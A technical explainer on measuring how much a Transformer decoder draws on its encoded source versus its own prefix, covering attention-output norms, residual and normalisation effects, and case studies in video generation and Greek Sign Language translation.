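# Measuring how much a decoder relies on its encoded input and on its own previous outputs

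## What the decoder combines at each step

An encoder-decoder model turns one sequence into another, such as a German sentence into an English one, a recording into a transcript, or a video of signing into text. The encoder reads the whole input (the source) and turns it into a list of vectors. The decoder then writes the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the source and on the prefix, meaning the tokens the decoder has already written.

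A decoder translating the German sentence "Sie hat Angst vor Hunden" should produce "She is afraid of dogs". If each word is one token, the prefix at the fifth step is a start token followed by "She is afraid of". This prefix narrows the next word to things people fear, but the decoder needs the German "Hunden" to predict "dogs". At the fourth step, "afraid" is almost enough to predict "of", although the German "vor" also points to it.

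For source tokens $x = (x_1, \dots, x_S)$ and output tokens $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, the model gives the output the probability

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $y_{<t} = (y_0, \dots, y_{t-1})$ is the prefix at decoding step $t$ and $y_0$ is the start token. Both sentences in the example close with an end-of-sentence token, so $S$ and $T$ are both 6. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, write the model this way. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, leave the start token out of the count, so by their convention the source accounts for the whole of the first prediction.

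Each factor in that product has its own balance between source and prefix. The web page *Source and Target Contributions to NMT Predictions* describes a natural guess that informative words depend mostly on the source and words such as determiners mostly on the prefix. The output alone cannot confirm this, since a correct "of" looks the same whichever input the decoder mainly relied on.

### Fluent text without a source

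Measuring the balance is useful in practice because a decoder can produce good sentences even when the source contains no useful information. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran the large-v3 version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on clips with no voice in them. It returned words for 61.9% of 42 clips of empty room tone and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) applied Whisper's own no-speech filter first and still found text for 44.25% of 800 environmental recordings.

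Researchers call such output a hallucination, but they define the term differently. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, define it as output that is detached from the source. In one of their examples, the model translates a German complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm into an English description of a hotel near the station. They exclude mistranslated names, which are still attempts to translate something in the source, and translations that leave part of the source out. They include "oscillatory" output, which repeats a phrase over and over. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, point out that some other researchers also require the output to be fluent. The stricter definition, fluent output that is detached from the source,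 is the useful one for comparing reliance on the source with reliance on the prefix.

Hallucinations are rare in translation. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins picked 3,415 outputs, most of them because a detector had scored them badly, and professional translators found 294 hallucinations among them.

The evidence is against defining hallucination as a low source share, meaning that a measuring method assigns only a small fraction of the prediction to the source. When Xu and colleagues compared 2,200 hallucinated translations with normal ones, the source share was slightly higher in the hallucinated ones, by about 0.1. Ferrando and colleagues found that it was clearly lower. These results may not contradict each other, because the two groups used different methods and triggered hallucinations differently. Xu and colleagues damaged the source, while Ferrando and colleagues inserted an unknown-word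 token into the prefix. In speech recognition, *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) treats the loss of grounding in the audio as necessary but not sufficient for fluent fabrication. The definition of hallucination therefore has to concern the output and its relation to the source, and what happens inside the decoder has to be studied separately.

### One decoder layer

Most current encoder-decoder models are versions of the Transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced. The encoder gives the decoder one vector per source position, $e_1, \dots, e_S$, each with $d$ entries (512 in the original model). The decoder is a stack of $L$ layers, originally six, and every layer has the same three modules.

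The decoder state after layer $\ell$ that is used to predict $y_t$ is written $h_t^{\ell}$. The initial state $h_t^{0}$ is the embedding of the latest prefix token, $y_{t-1}$, plus a vector that encodes its position. For example, if $y_4$ is "of" and $y_5$ is "dogs", then $h_5^{0}$ contains the embedding of "of", and the decoder uses the state after the last layer to predict "dogs".

**Self-attention** gathers information from the prefix positions. The model compares a query computed from the current state with a key computed from each prefix state, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

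$$\alpha_{t,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q h_t^{\ell-1}) \cdot (W_K h_j^{\ell-1})}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad j = 1, \dots, t,$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. During training a mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so that no token can leak backwards. Each weight then multiplies the value vector $W_V h_j^{\ell-1}$ of its position. The module does this in $H$ parallel copies called heads (eight in the original), each with its own matrices, and an output projection $W_O$ brings the results together:

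$$s_t = \sum_{k=1}^{H} W_O^{k} \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{t,j}^{k}\, W_V^{k} h_j^{\ell-1} + b_O .$$

The vector $s_t$ is the attention output of self-attention. A residual connection carries the old state past the module and adds it back, and layer normalisation follows:

$$u_t = \mathrm{LN}(h_t^{\ell-1} + s_t), \qquad \mathrm{LN}(v) = \gamma \odot \frac{v - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $v$, $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and training sets the gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$. With a gain of 1 and a bias of 0, every normalised vector has length $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 22.6 for 512 entries.

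**Cross-attention** repeats the procedure with one change. The query comes from $u_t$, but the keys and values come from the encoder output:

$$c_t = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \hat W_O^{k} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \hat\alpha_{t,i}^{k}\, \hat W_V^{k} e_i + \hat b_O, \qquad m_t = \mathrm{LN}(u_t + c_t).$$

The hats mark this module's weights. At step 5, a head would ideally have most of its weight on $e_5$, the vector at "Hunden". Even then, $c_5$ would contain information about more than that word, because the encoder has already mixed each position with its neighbours.

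**The feed-forward block** works on each position alone and closes the layer:

$$h_t^{\ell} = \mathrm{LN}(m_t + \mathrm{FFN}(m_t)), \qquad \mathrm{FFN}(v) = W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 v + b_1) + b_2 .$$

The feed-forward block adds no new information from the source or the prefix, but it makes their contributions hard to separate. Suppose the prefix contributes 3 to an inner unit and the source contributes −2. The unit outputs $\max(0, 3-2) = 1$. Given each contribution separately, it would output 3 and 0, which don't add up to 1. The mathematics alone doesn't determine how to divide the 1 between the two inputs, so any method that traces their shares through the block has to assume a rule or skip the block.

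After the last layer, a matrix maps $h_t^{L}$ to one logit per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns the logits into $P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$.

### Normalising after or before

The equations above normalise after each addition, as the original Transformer did. Many later models instead normalise the input of each module and do not normalise the sum. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, write out both orders for a layer without cross-attention, and the cross-attention module follows the same pattern. The two orders are shown below, where SA is self-attention, CA is cross-attention and $e$ is the whole encoder output.

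| Stage | Normalising after each addition (post-norm) | Normalising before each module (pre-norm) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | $u_t = \mathrm{LN}(h_t^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{SA}(h_{\le t}^{\ell-1}))$ | $u_t = h_t^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{SA}(\mathrm{LN}(h_{\le t}^{\ell-1}))$ |
| Cross-attention | $m_t = \mathrm{LN}(u_t + \mathrm{CA}(u_t, e))$ | $m_t = u_t + \mathrm{CA}(\mathrm{LN}(u_t), e)$ |
| Feed-forward | $h_t^{\ell} = \mathrm{LN}(m_t + \mathrm{FFN}(m_t))$ | $h_t^{\ell} = m_t + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(m_t))$ |
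| After the last layer | nothing further | one final $\mathrm{LN}$ |

Developers switched from post-norm to pre-norm to make training easier. Post-norm models need a warm-up phase in which the learning rate rises slowly from near zero. Xiong and colleagues trained a post-norm German-English model that reached a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) of about 34 with warm-up and 8.45 without it. Their pre-norm models trained without warm-up. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) calls pre-norm the current standard, but much of the translation-model research relevant to source and prefix used post-norm models.

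For measurement the order matters a good deal. In a pre-norm decoder nothing rescales the running sum, so the state before the final normalisation is a plain total:

$$h_t^{L} = h_t^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( s_t^{\ell} + c_t^{\ell} + f_t^{\ell} \right),$$

with $f_t^{\ell}$ for the output of the feed-forward block. One can point at the terms $c_t^{\ell}$ and say that this is what cross-attention added. In a post-norm decoder every later normalisation shrinks or stretches what came before, and a vector that was long when it entered may count for little at the end.

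*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that pre-norm states can grow very large over the layers. An attention output of the same length then changes the state's direction less. For example, an output of length 5, at right angles to the state, turns a state of length 10 by about 27 degrees but a state of length 100 by only about 3 degrees. The same paper describes a newer arrangement, Peri-LN, which normalises the output of each module as well as its input. With Peri-LN, the length of an attention output would mostly reflect the learned gain and bias, so comparing lengths would reveal little about how much either input mattered.

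### Two routes for the prefix, one for the source

At step 5, the word "of" has the embedding $h_5^0$, which reaches the first layer's output by two routes. It is one of the five positions that self-attention sums over to produce $s_5$, and the residual connection also adds it directly. The earlier prefix words reach the output through $s_5$, and the German words reach it only through the cross-attention output $c_5$.

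Comparing only $s_t$ with $c_t$ therefore leaves out part of the prefix. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sub-layer Functionalities of Transformer Decoder*, put the residual connection on the prefix side for this reason. Their prefix module consists of self-attention and its residual connection, their source module consists of cross-attention alone, and a separate fusion module contains the addition that joins the two.

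The residual connection around cross-attention also explains why attention weights alone cannot show how much the decoder relies on the source and how much on the prefix. The weights over the source add up to 1 at every step, however much the decoder uses the source. A model can put the weight on a position whose value vector is close to zero, so the source contributes little. Ferrando and colleagues found that, in almost every layer, the residual connection contributed more to the result when cross-attention gave more weight to the source's end-of-sentence token. A map of the weights would show heavy attention to the source at these steps, even though the prefix information was passing through nearly unchanged.

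The contributions of the source and the prefix are not fully separate, for two reasons. First, the query for cross-attention comes from $u_t$, so the prefix helps to decide which source positions get weight, and $c_t$ always depends on both. Decoders that Yang and colleagues built without self-attention were markedly worse at matching source words to output words. Second, from the second layer on, the states that self-attention reads already contain source information from the cross-attention below, so the "prefix route" also carries information about the source.

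### Size, origin and effect

When people ask how much a decoder relies on its source, they may be asking about size, origin, or effect. Size is the length of the vector each module adds to the state. Origin is where the information in the final state came from. Effect is how the prediction would change if one of the inputs were different. Even in a toy case, a decoder can rely heavily on its source by one of these measures and only slightly by another.

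Suppose the final state has only two entries, $a$ and $b$. The logit of "dogs" is $a + b$ and the logit of "cats" is $a - b$. The prefix adds the vector $(4, 0)$ and the source adds $(0, 1)$, so the source supplies 20% of the total length. The logits are 5 and 3, which gives "dogs" 88% of the probability that the two words share. Removing the source makes both logits 4, an even split, while removing the prefix leaves "dogs" at 88%. The source therefore determines the split between these two words, and the prefix only raises both of them above the rest of the vocabulary.

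Comparing the norms of $s_t$ and $c_t$ measures their relative size. This method is appealing because it needs one run of the model and no theory about what the vectors mean, but it does not account for their directions, as the toy case shows.

Two families of methods address origin. One works forwards, estimating how much each input vector contributes to each output vector and combining the estimates layer by layer. Ferrando and colleagues' method, which belongs to this family, stops at the last decoder state, before the logits, so it gives the same shares for every candidate word. The other family works backwards from one candidate's logit, dividing it through the layers until each input token is assigned a part, called its relevance. Voita and colleagues use a version that keeps the total constant across layers, so the source and prefix shares add up to 1. Both families divide up a completed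 computation using rules that researchers had to choose.

Measuring an input's effect requires an intervention, in which the experimenter changes or removes that input, runs the model again and compares the outputs. At step 4, where the decoder writes "of", a tracing method may assign a good part of the prediction to "vor", since information from "vor" did flow into the state. But if "vor" is deleted from the German sentence, the model may still write "of", because "afraid" in the prefix makes "of" likely. Neither result is wrong. The effects of removing the source and of removing the prefix also need not add up to a fixed total. If either input is enough on its own, both effects can be near zero. If the prediction needs both, removing either one can eliminate it. An intervention therefore doesn't give a source share unless the experimenter adds a rule for dividing the total.

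## Measuring the size of the two attention outputs

The most direct way to compare the influence of the source and the prefix is to measure the length of the vector that each attention module adds to the decoder's state. The experimenter saves the self-attention output $s_t^{\ell}$ and the cross-attention output $c_t^{\ell}$ at every layer and decoding step. Translating "Sie hat Angst vor Hunden" with a six-layer decoder takes six steps, which gives 36 pairs of vectors. If the experimenter supplies the whole English sentence in advance (forced decoding), one run produces all 36 pairs.

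The next step is to take the Euclidean norm of each vector and combine the two norms into one number. Leaving out the indices, the usual options are

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\|c\|}{\|s\|}, \qquad \text{share} = \frac{\|c\|}{\|s\| + \|c\|}, \qquad \text{difference} = \|s\| - \|c\| .$$

If the self-attention output has norm 4 and the cross-attention output has norm 1, the ratio is 0.25, the source share is 20% and the difference is 3. The ratio and the share contain the same information, but the ratio has no upper limit and becomes very large at steps where self-attention adds almost nothing. The difference depends on the scale of the vectors, so it is risky to compare it across layers. If both outputs double in length, the difference doubles, while the ratio and the share stay the same.

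The 20% is a share of length only, not of information or of effect on the prediction.

### What attention weights leave out

Attention weights are easier to get than output vectors, and many researchers have used them to judge which inputs matter. But the weights add up to 1 in both modules, so they can't be used to compare how much the two modules contribute. The information about size is in the vectors that the weights multiply.

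Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring those vectors. They rewrote the output of an attention head as a sum with one term per attended position. For a cross-attention head, the sum is

$$c_t = \sum_{i=1}^{S} \hat\alpha_{t,i}\, f(e_i), \qquad f(e) = \hat W_O\,(\hat W_V\, e + \hat b_V),$$

where $\hat b_V$ is a bias that some models add to the value vector. Position $i$ then contributes a vector of length $\hat\alpha_{t,i}\,\|f(e_i)\|$. A position with a weight of 0.9 and a transformed vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09. One with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5, over five times as much.

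Such mismatches are common in trained models. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT, an encoder-only language model that fills in missing words, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. In one head, the length of $f(x)$ ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so the contributions of two positions with the same weight could differ thirteenfold in size. For BERT's separator token, which gets a lot of attention, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, meaning that the vector tended to be shorter where the weight was higher. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their weights were about the same.

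Cross-attention in translation models follows a similar pattern. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, trained a German-English Transformer five times from different random starting points. Each model learned a value vector of almost zero length for one common token. This was usually the source's end-of-sentence token, but in the fifth model it was the final full stop. Attention weight on that token therefore brings in almost nothing from the source.

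Ferrando and Costa-jussà also plotted the norm of the whole cross-attention output at each step of one sentence, whose translation begins "Commissioner, ladies and gentlemen". The norm was low at "and" and at "gentlemen", as one would hope, since "ladies" makes both words easy to guess. Norms are most useful for comparing different steps at the same layer of the same model, because the weights and normalisation settings are then the same and only the inputs differ. Comparing self-attention with cross-attention is harder, because the two modules have separate weights and add their outputs at different points in the layer.

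### Four meanings of "the average difference"

There are at least four ways to compute "the average difference between the two attention outputs", and they can lead to different conclusions about which module is stronger. The table applies them to a self-attention output of $(2, -2, 2, -2)$, with norm 4, and a cross-attention output of $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, with norm 1. The last column shows the results with the two vectors swapped.

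| Reading | Formula | Result | Result after exchanging the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of norms | $\lVert s\rVert - \lVert c\rVert$ | 3 | −3 |
| Signed mean of the difference vector | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_k (s_k - c_k)$ | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute difference | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_k \lvert s_k - c_k\rvert$ | 2 | 2 |
| Difference of mean absolute values | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_k \lvert s_k\rvert - \frac{1}{d}\sum_k \lvert c_k\rvert$ | 1.5 | −1.5 |

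In this example, the signed mean wrongly makes cross-attention look stronger. The entries of the self-attention output cancel, so its mean is 0, while the much shorter cross-attention output has a mean of 0.5. The signed mean measures only how far each vector points in the direction where all entries are equal, not its overall size. *SignAttention* (Dal Bianco, Stanchi and colleagues, 2024) bases its argument on the magnitude of the two vectors but describes averaging their difference over the embedding dimensions, which reads like a signed mean.

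The mean absolute difference also doesn't show which module produced the longer vector, since it is 2 in both columns. It measures how far apart the two vectors are, so two outputs of the same length that point in opposite directions would get a large value.

The other two readings do compare sizes, but one uses the Euclidean norm and the other uses the mean absolute value. The Euclidean norm squares the entries, so it gives more weight to a few large ones. For example, suppose the self-attention output is $(3, 0, 0, 0)$ and the cross-attention output is $(1, 1, 1, 1)$. Self-attention is larger by the norm (3 versus 2), but smaller by the mean absolute value (0.75 versus 1). Both definitions are valid, but a result that reverses when one replaces the other is fragile, and any report of it should mention the reversal.

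### The residual connection and normalisation

Comparing $s$ with $c$ leaves out the residual connection and layer normalisation. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extends the norm-based method to include both.

The extension works because layer normalisation, for all its squaring and dividing, splits exactly over a sum once the standard deviation is known. If $y = y_1 + y_2 + \dots$ enters the normalisation, then

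$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j g(y_j) + \beta, \qquad g(y_j) = \gamma \odot \frac{y_j - \mathrm{mean}(y_j)}{\sigma(y)} .$$

Each part loses its own mean, and every part is divided by the standard deviation of the whole sum. The learned gain $\gamma$ then rescales the entries. The bias $\beta$ belongs to none of the parts, and the method leaves it out. In a post-norm decoder, the state $u_t$ and the cross-attention output $c_t$ enter the same normalisation, so one can define a source share for that layer as

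$$\frac{\|g(c_t)\|}{\|g(u_t)\| + \|g(c_t)\|} .$$

In the earlier example, suppose the old state equals the self-attention output, $(2, -2, 2, -2)$. Their sum is $(4, -4, 4, -4)$, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. With a gain of 1 and a bias of 0, normalisation divides everything by 4. The self-attention part that reaches the cross-attention module is therefore $(0.5, -0.5, 0.5, -0.5)$, with norm 1. The module's own output also has norm 1, so the ratio between the two has fallen from 4-to-1 to 1-to-1 before they are combined.

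The next normalisation removes the cross-attention output altogether. The state $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ plus $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ is $(1.5, -0.5, 1.5, -0.5)$. Subtracting the mean of 0.5 brings back $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, as if cross-attention had done nothing. Layer normalisation erases any vector whose entries are all equal, and that erased component is the only thing the signed mean measures. A pre-norm model keeps it in the running sum, but every module, and the final step before the logits, reads that sum through a normalisation that takes it out. (Some models use a normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean, and there the component survives.)

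A cross-attention output of $(0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5)$ has the same norm of 1 but a mean of 0, so it survives. For this vector, the source share depends on what the calculation includes:

| What the calculation includes | Length on the prefix side | Length of the cross-attention output | Source share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two attention outputs only | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| The old state as well, without normalisation | 8 | 1 | 11% |
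| The old state as well, after the first normalisation | 2 | 1 | 33% |

The second row applies to a pre-norm layer, which does not rescale the sum between the self-attention and cross-attention steps. The third row applies to a post-norm layer. The second normalisation divides both parts by the same number, so it does not change the 33% if the gain is 1 and both parts have zero mean.

In real models, the residual connection makes a bigger difference than the normalisation. Kobayashi and colleagues measured what fraction of each BERT state comes from other words in the text and what fraction from the word's own earlier state. BERT has no cross-attention or prefix, but it has the same kind of post-norm attention blocks.

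| What the method counts in BERT | Average share from other words |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Lengths of the weighted vectors | 85.2% |
| Lengths, with the residual connection | 22.3% |
| Lengths, with the residual connection and normalisation | 18.8% |

RoBERTa, a related model, gave almost the same sequence, ending at 16.2%. The drop from 85% to 22% means the residual connection carries a much longer vector than the one attention adds. The researchers attribute the last drop to the learned gain, which shrinks the entries where attention's contribution is large. The values behind BERT's average range from 1.3% to 61.3%, and the smallest BERT model averaged 37%. These figures may not hold for a translation decoder, which has to bring in information from a second sequence, but they show that leaving out the residual connection can change the result fourfold.

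A part's length in this exact split does not equal the change that removing it would cause, because the split uses the standard deviation from the finished run, which depends on all the parts together. In the last example, the sum of the state and the cross-attention output has a standard deviation of about 1.12. Without the cross-attention output, the standard deviation would be 1, so the prefix part would be about 12% longer.

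### Choices that change the number

To compare modules, the experimenter needs to save the heads' results after the output projection $W_O$, because their length before it is partly an accident of training. Suppose someone multiplies all of cross-attention's value vectors by 10 and divides its output projection by 10. The model still computes exactly the same thing, but the vectors before the projection are ten times longer. Ferrando and Costa-jussà measured value vectors from before the projection, which is fine for their purpose because they compared positions within one head.

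The output projection usually adds a fixed vector $b_O$ at every step. If this vector has length 0.8, a cross-attention module that collects nothing from the source still has an output of length 0.8. It helps to compute the norm without $b_O$ as well, since a constant can't reflect reliance on either input. The value bias $b_V$, however, may cancel the rest of a value vector and leave it near zero. Splitting off the bias would then turn one tiny vector into two long ones pointing in opposite directions. Kobayashi and colleagues avoid this by keeping $b_V$ inside $f(x)$ for each position.

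**The residual connection.** In the first layer, the old state comes entirely from the prefix because cross-attention hasn't added anything to it yet. In higher layers, it also contains what cross-attention added in the layers below. Counting all of it as prefix in these layers makes the source share too low, and the error tends to grow with depth. The share calculated for a higher layer therefore measures only what that layer's cross-attention adds. Calculating a source share for the whole decoder requires tracing contributions through the layers.

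Cross-attention plays different roles in different layers. In the German-English model that Kobayashi and colleagues trained, lower layers mostly attended to the source word for the token the decoder had just written, and higher layers mostly attended to the source word for the next token. When the source contained "ein Schüler" and the decoder had just written "a", the lower layers focused on "ein" and the higher ones on "Schüler". A large cross-attention output in a low layer may therefore have more to do with the word just written than with the prediction, and averaging over all layers mixes the two.

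The way the norms are averaged across layers can reverse the result. Suppose the self-attention and cross-attention norms are 1 and 3 in one layer and 9 and 1 in another. The ratios of cross-attention to self-attention are 3 and 0.11, which average about 1.6, so cross-attention looks stronger. Adding up the norms first gives 4 against 10, a ratio of 0.4, so self-attention looks stronger. Plotting each layer separately avoids this choice. In a pre-norm model, one can also add up the cross-attention vectors from all layers and take the norm of the total, since the model itself adds these vectors into one sum.

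The norm should be computed after summing the heads, because the model only uses their sum. If one head adds $(3, 0)$ and another adds $(-3, 0)$, the average of their norms is 3, but together they add nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues also sum the heads first when they measure a whole multi-head module. The same order applies to source positions, because the norms of their separate contributions can add up to much more than the norm of $c_t$.

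### Length without direction

The outputs of the two modules can also cancel each other. Suppose self-attention adds $(3, 0)$ and cross-attention adds $(-2, 0)$. The source share by length is 40%, but cross-attention removes two thirds of what self-attention added, leaving $(1, 0)$. If cross-attention had added $(2, 0)$ instead, the sum would be $(5, 0)$, but the norms and the source share would be the same.

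A simple remedy is to report the cosine similarity of the two outputs next to their norms:

$$\cos(s, c) = \frac{s \cdot c}{\|s\|\,\|c\|}, \qquad \|s + c\|^2 = \|s\|^2 + \|c\|^2 + 2\,\|s\|\,\|c\|\cos(s, c).$$

When the cosine is 1, the lengths add, and when it is −1, one is subtracted from the other. At 0 the vectors are at right angles, so neither lengthens or shortens the other's contribution. In a post-norm model, the right vector to compare with $c$ is the rescaled self-attention part, since the gain may have changed its direction.

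The cosine still doesn't measure whether the prediction depends on either direction. In the toy case with "dogs" and "cats", the longer vector had no effect on the split between the two words. A long vector could even raise the logits of all words by the same amount, which leaves every probability unchanged. Projecting each contribution onto a token's logit takes this into account, but it is not enough for lower layers, because a later module may transform a component with no direct effect on the logits into one that changes them.

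### Norms and cosines in a video model

In *Motif-Video 2B*, Cheung, Ha and colleagues (2026) combined the two measurements in a diffusion model that generates video from a text prompt. The model starts with random noise and removes it over 50 steps, working on all the video tokens at once, so it has no prefix. The text serves as the source, and self-attention operates on the unfinished video and the text together.

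At high resolution, that arrangement made the videos follow their prompts less closely, because the text had to share the attention weights with a growing number of video tokens. The developers therefore added a cross-attention module, which attends only to the text, to 16 of the model's blocks. To check that these modules were contributing, they computed the Frobenius norm of the cross-attention output, after its output projection, in every block at every step. This norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so one number covers all the video tokens.

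On average, the norm of the cross-attention output was 7.6% of the norm of the self-attention output. The highest value was 21.7%, and the weakest block contributed 5.2%. The first block had the highest average, 10.6%. Cross-attention was most active in the early steps, when the video was still mostly noise. The average cosine between the two outputs was about −0.008, so they were almost at right angles. If the 7.6% is typical, adding the cross-attention output turns the self-attention output by about 4 degrees and hardly changes its length.

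The 7.6% is not the text's share of the total, because self-attention in these blocks also reads the text, so some of the text's influence is in the denominator. The denominator is also not quite clear. Cheung and colleagues call it the self-attention output, but in their equations it is also the state to which the module adds its result, so it may include the residual connection. If it does, the ratio to self-attention alone could be very different.

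They take the near-zero cosine as evidence that cross-attention supplies information along directions almost absent from the self-attention output. That is possible, but the cosine is weak evidence for it. The model's states have 1,536 entries, and two random vectors of that size nearly always have a cosine within about 0.05 of zero. An average near zero can also result from positive and negative values that cancel. The cosine does make it unlikely that cross-attention mainly amplifies or reverses what self-attention has just added.

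Turning the modules off gave more telling evidence. The developers did this in all 16 blocks, at a lower resolution and with a checkpoint from before the last training stage, and started each pair of videos from the same noise. Without cross-attention, a person who should have been pushing a cart pulled it instead. A prompt for a green bird produced green leaves and no bird, and a clock and a backpack merged into one object. These are only three prompts, and a model trained with a module may perform badly when that module is removed. Still, an attention output less than a tenth as long as the other can evidently determine what appears on the screen, perhaps because its small changes of direction build up over 16 blocks and 50 steps.

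## Two studies of attention output size, in sign language and text translation

Two studies of small translation models examine how a decoder's reliance shifts between source and prefix from one token to the next. The norms from Motif-Video 2B can't show this because that model has no prefix. In a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper, Dal Bianco and colleagues compared the two attention outputs at every step of a sign language model. In 2021, Ferrando and Costa-jussà worked out how a German-English model changes the norm of its cross-attention output.

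### A one-layer decoder for Greek Sign Language

The sign language study uses 10,290 videos in which different signers repeat 331 sentences. Each video comes with glosses, which are written labels for the signs in the order the signer makes them, such as BABY BIRTH EARLY. Because each gloss matches a single sign, it is easy to check whether the model attends to the right part of the video.

The model's input is the position of points on the signer's body in each frame, not the video itself. A convolution along the time axis turns these positions into one vector per frame. The model then has one encoder layer and one decoder layer, with vectors of only 16 entries. Its word error rate was 0.09, or about nine errors per 100 glosses.

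At each decoding step, Dal Bianco and colleagues subtracted the cross-attention output from the self-attention output and averaged the result over the 16 dimensions. They read a positive value as a stronger contribution from the earlier glosses and a negative value as a stronger one from the video. For BABY BIRTH EARLY, the video dominated at the first gloss, and the earlier glosses had more influence after that. They then averaged the values over the 714 test videos that the model translated correctly, about 81% of the test set, grouping the sentences by length. In sentences of up to five glosses, the contribution of self-attention relative to cross-attention increased with every step.

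The cross-attention weights also had a pattern. For each gloss, the decoder attended to a cluster of neighbouring frames, and the cluster moved forward through the video from one gloss to the next, which makes a diagonal on a plot of glosses against frames. Both patterns were weaker in longer sentences. In sentences with eight or nine glosses, only the first two glosses still had anything like a diagonal.

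The same paper describes three variants of the model, and their results limit how far the main finding extends.

| Vector size | Output | Word error rate | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Glosses | 0.09 | Frame clusters in sign order, and a shift from video to prefix |
| 32 | Glosses | 0.06 | Patterns not found |
| 64 | Glosses | 0.08 | Patterns not found |
| 16 | Greek text | 0.10 | Frame clusters, but no diagonal; cross-attention stronger at most sentence lengths |

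The shift towards the prefix therefore comes from the least accurate of the three gloss models. Dal Bianco and colleagues suggest that a larger encoder can store information about the whole video in a few frames, and the 32-entry model's encoder did attend mostly to the last frames. That would explain why the diagonal disappears, but not obviously why the balance between self-attention and cross-attention would change too. The result for Greek text is harder to dismiss, because the vector size is the same and only the output differs. Greek text doesn't follow the order of the signs, so the decoder may need to go back to the video more often.

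### What the shift may be measuring

Dal Bianco and colleagues give no formula for their measure. If it is a signed mean, as their description suggests, its sign doesn't show which module contributed more.

The measured quantities cannot be attention weights, although one of the researchers' captions confusingly calls them that instead of outputs. Weights add up to 1, so their average is $1/t$ over $t$ prefix tokens and $1/S$ over $S$ frames. With 100 frames, the difference between these averages would be 0.99 at the first step and 0.24 at the fourth. It would start high and fall, which is the opposite of what the researchers reported.

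The single decoder layer is an advantage here because no cross-attention comes before the self-attention. The self-attention output therefore depends only on the glosses already written and can be attributed to the prefix.

The single layer also makes the first step easy to interpret. The only prefix token is the start token, which gets a weight of 1, so the self-attention output is the same vector for every video and can't help the decoder choose BABY over some other first gloss. Any model that gets the first gloss right has to take it from the video, however long the two vectors are. The later steps are therefore the informative ones, and judging them requires a baseline for how the measure changes simply because the prefix grows.

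Memorised sentences could also produce the shift, as Dal Bianco and colleagues acknowledge. Only 47 different sentences in the data have seven or more glosses. With so few candidates, the first two glosses may be enough to identify the sentence, and the model can recite the rest. This would fit the faint diagonal at the first two glosses of the longer sentences. (Their counts have a gap, though. They put 84% of the videos in 201 sentences with fewer than six glosses and the other 16% in the 47 long ones, which leaves no videos for the remaining 83 sentences.)

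The choice of test set probably made reciting easier. *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning-based Methods for Sign Language Recognition* (Adaloglou, Chatzis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the dataset with two ways of dividing it. One keeps a signer's recordings out of training and has 881 test videos, while the other keeps whole sentences out of training and has 1,043. Since 714 is 81% of 881, the sign language model was probably tested on a new signer performing sentences that were in its training data.

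That difference is large for other models on the same data. One recogniser that Adaloglou and colleagues trained had an error rate of 6.75% with a new signer and 42.33% with new sentences. They noticed that on new sentences, all their models tended to predict combinations of glosses similar to those in the training data. These models were convolutional and recurrent networks, but a Transformer could reuse the 331 sentences in the same way.

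If the decoder is reciting memorised sentences, it really does rely mostly on the prefix, so the measurement would still be correct. But it would be weak evidence about how the model translates sentences it has never seen. A newer dataset, *Isharah-Selfie* (2026), makes it possible to test for memorisation. It has one test with new signers and another with 311 videos of 50 sentences that are absent from training. If the shift also appeared on those 50 sentences, memorised whole sentences could not be the cause.

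Another problem is that Dal Bianco and colleagues leave out incorrect translations, arguing that explaining a false output would be meaningless. It would be most useful to know whether the decoder was ignoring the video when its output is wrong. Keeping only correct translations may also favour sentences that the model has memorised.

### Later work on sign language

Dal Bianco and colleagues did not intervene, for example by hiding some frames or changing a gloss in the prefix. In *Grounding or Guessing?*, Hamidullah, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) did intervene on models that translate German and Chinese sign language into text. They compared a model trained with glosses as an intermediate step with a gloss-free one, which learned directly from video and text.

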